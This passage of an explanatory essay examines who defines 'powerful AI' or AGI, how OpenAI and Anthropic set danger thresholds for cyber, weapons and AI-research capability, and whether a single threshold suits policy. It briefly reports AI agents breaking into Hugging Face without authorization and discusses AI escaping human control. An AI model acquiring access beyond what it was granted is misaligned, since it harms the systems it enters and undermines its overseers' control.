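The audit is useful because whoever controls the definition also controls when a company can claim to have reached the threshold, which can affect share prices, regulation and contracts. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by an interested company to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The standard might be good, but its authorship gives people a reason to check it. The framework also introduces "definitional sovereignty", a country's ability to challenge, certify and revise a definition that it has imported. For instance, a government that had copied the phrase "powerful AI" into law in 2025 would have had to choose between Amodei's six properties and the four that Anthropic sent to the White House.

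DAF-AGI is still one person's proposal, and Aguilera Briones acknowledges that independent users need to test it before it can be called validated. A more basic limit is that a disinterested committee can write a useless definition. Metaculus, for example, has no product to sell, but its question about weakly general AI still depends on a contest that has closed.

The direction of a company's bias is not always obvious. Anthropic might want to attract customers and investors by declaring that powerful AI has been reached, or it might prefer not to say so because that would invite regulation. An auditor who knows only that the company has a stake in the decision cannot tell which way to correct for it.

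Legislators may soon have to write their own definition. Common Dreams reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill in September 2026 to ban superintelligent systems. A court could not enforce such a ban without a way to identify one of these systems, and the descriptions in public debate are of little help. Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned in November of superintelligence "1,000 times smarter and more capable than humans in every field", but intelligence has no unit that would allow such a measurement. Will Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that democratic governments, not technology companies, should be setting the agenda. If they do, they will need technical staff who can test models, or they will have to rely on the companies' terms and evidence.

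### Thresholds that trigger safeguards

AI companies already formally decide whether a model has reached a threshold for a particular danger. Reaching one is supposed to change what the company does.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for cyberattacks. A model is High if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out the Critical level for GPT-6 Astra, and it paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stronger security controls. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* named Astra as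 OpenAI's first Critical model. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

None of this required anyone to settle whether Astra was AGI. The narrower question of whether it could break into a well-defended system was easier to answer, because testers can give a model such a system and see. Even so, OpenAI was unsure of the answer for several weeks and acted before it was certain.

Anthropic's thresholds for biological and chemical weapons are harder to test, because testers cannot let anyone build such a weapon. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that the model had not reached the threshold for novel weapons. Both statements can be true, but deciding whether significant help is enough for a novel weapon takes judgement, and Anthropic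 made that decision about its own model.

Anthropic has also tried to define a dangerous speed-up in AI research. Its 2025 Responsible Scaling Policy set one threshold at AI that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. A model would reach a higher threshold if it could help fit two years of growth in effective computing power into one. This measure counts better algorithms as well as more chips, and the policy estimated that it had grown about 35-fold a year for the best models between 2018 and 2024. Two years of such growth is an increase of 35 × 35, or roughly 1,000-fold.

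This figure is clear, but Anthropic could not measure the lower threshold as clearly. According to the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the model had saturated most of the automatic tests for that threshold. Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought that better tools could turn the model into a replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months. These employees knew the work well and would probably notice if a model could do it. But they worked for the company whose plans depended on the answer, and another laboratory cannot repeat the survey.

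A company can also change what happens once it reaches a threshold. When Anthropic rewrote the policy later that month, it dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic can argue that pausing would achieve little if others carried on. But a threshold is reassuring to outsiders only if the company keeps both the definition and its commitment to act when the threshold is reached.

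Companies sometimes act without a formal threshold. 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), a Chinese summary of a June interview, reports Amodei's explanation for holding back Mythos. The model could find and exploit software flaws by itself and had discovered 271 new ones in Firefox. Anthropic thought defences were not ready and accepted a commercial loss by delaying the release.

### Is a single threshold useful?

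Amodei explains in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he names one level because that is where he becomes concerned for civilisation as a whole. A government prepared only for a model that writes misleading advertisements would be badly unprepared for a country of 50 million geniuses. The boundary can be vague for this purpose, just as defence planners can prepare for an invasion without deciding how many soldiers make one.

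In *AGI is not a milestone*, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue instead that no level of capability will make AI suddenly transform the economy or escape human control, so a company's announcement of AGI would give businesses and governments no reason to do anything differently. They contrast AGI with the first nuclear test in 1945. Everyone who saw the test knew that it had worked, and its importance did not depend on how quickly companies found uses for it. AI, they argue, affects the economy only as organisations redesign their work around it, which usually takes decades.

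They also distinguish capability from power. A system may be able to run a company or operate a weapon, but people decide whether to give it access. We could therefore recognise AGI only in retrospect, because the effects that make the term interesting depend on choices people have not yet made when the system appears.

The argument about the economy is persuasive, and Amodei accepts much of it. His own list of limits includes slow experiments and human institutions, although he expects powerful AI to overcome them much faster than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. The argument about control is weaker. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 without authorization from anyone, which shows that a capable system can acquire some access for itself. But the incident also counts against waiting for one big threshold, because the harm came from agents that were well short of powerful AI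 by any demanding standard.

Amodei's own description of progress also makes a single threshold look less important. In the June interview summarised by 虎嗅网, he says that AI was already making Anthropic's research 20 to 30 percent more productive, that this figure was rising exponentially, and that there is no single moment at which self-improvement runs out of control. If so, powerful AI is a point he has picked on a smooth curve. Picking one can still be reasonable, as countries do when they set a voting age, but it would be a mistake to expect the world to change on the day a system qualifies.

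The two views conflict less if we separate preparing for a situation from deciding when to act. A scenario such as the country of geniuses can help a government see what it lacks, even if the scenario has no sharp boundary. To decide when to act, Sarma and colleagues recommend different observable triggers for each policy. Safety measures should respond to what models can do, while help for workers can respond to actual job losses. A government that used powerful AI as the trigger for both would probably act too late on cyberattacks, which require only a few of the abilities in the definition, and possibly too early on employment, which depends more on how widely AI is used than on what it can do.

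Sarma and colleagues also suggest two signs that should lead planners to stop assuming AGI is far away. One is that AI can complete weeks-long software projects on its own. The port of Bun to Rust comes close, although an engineer supervised the agents. The other is that AI has substantially automated more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26 percent of its AI research in August.
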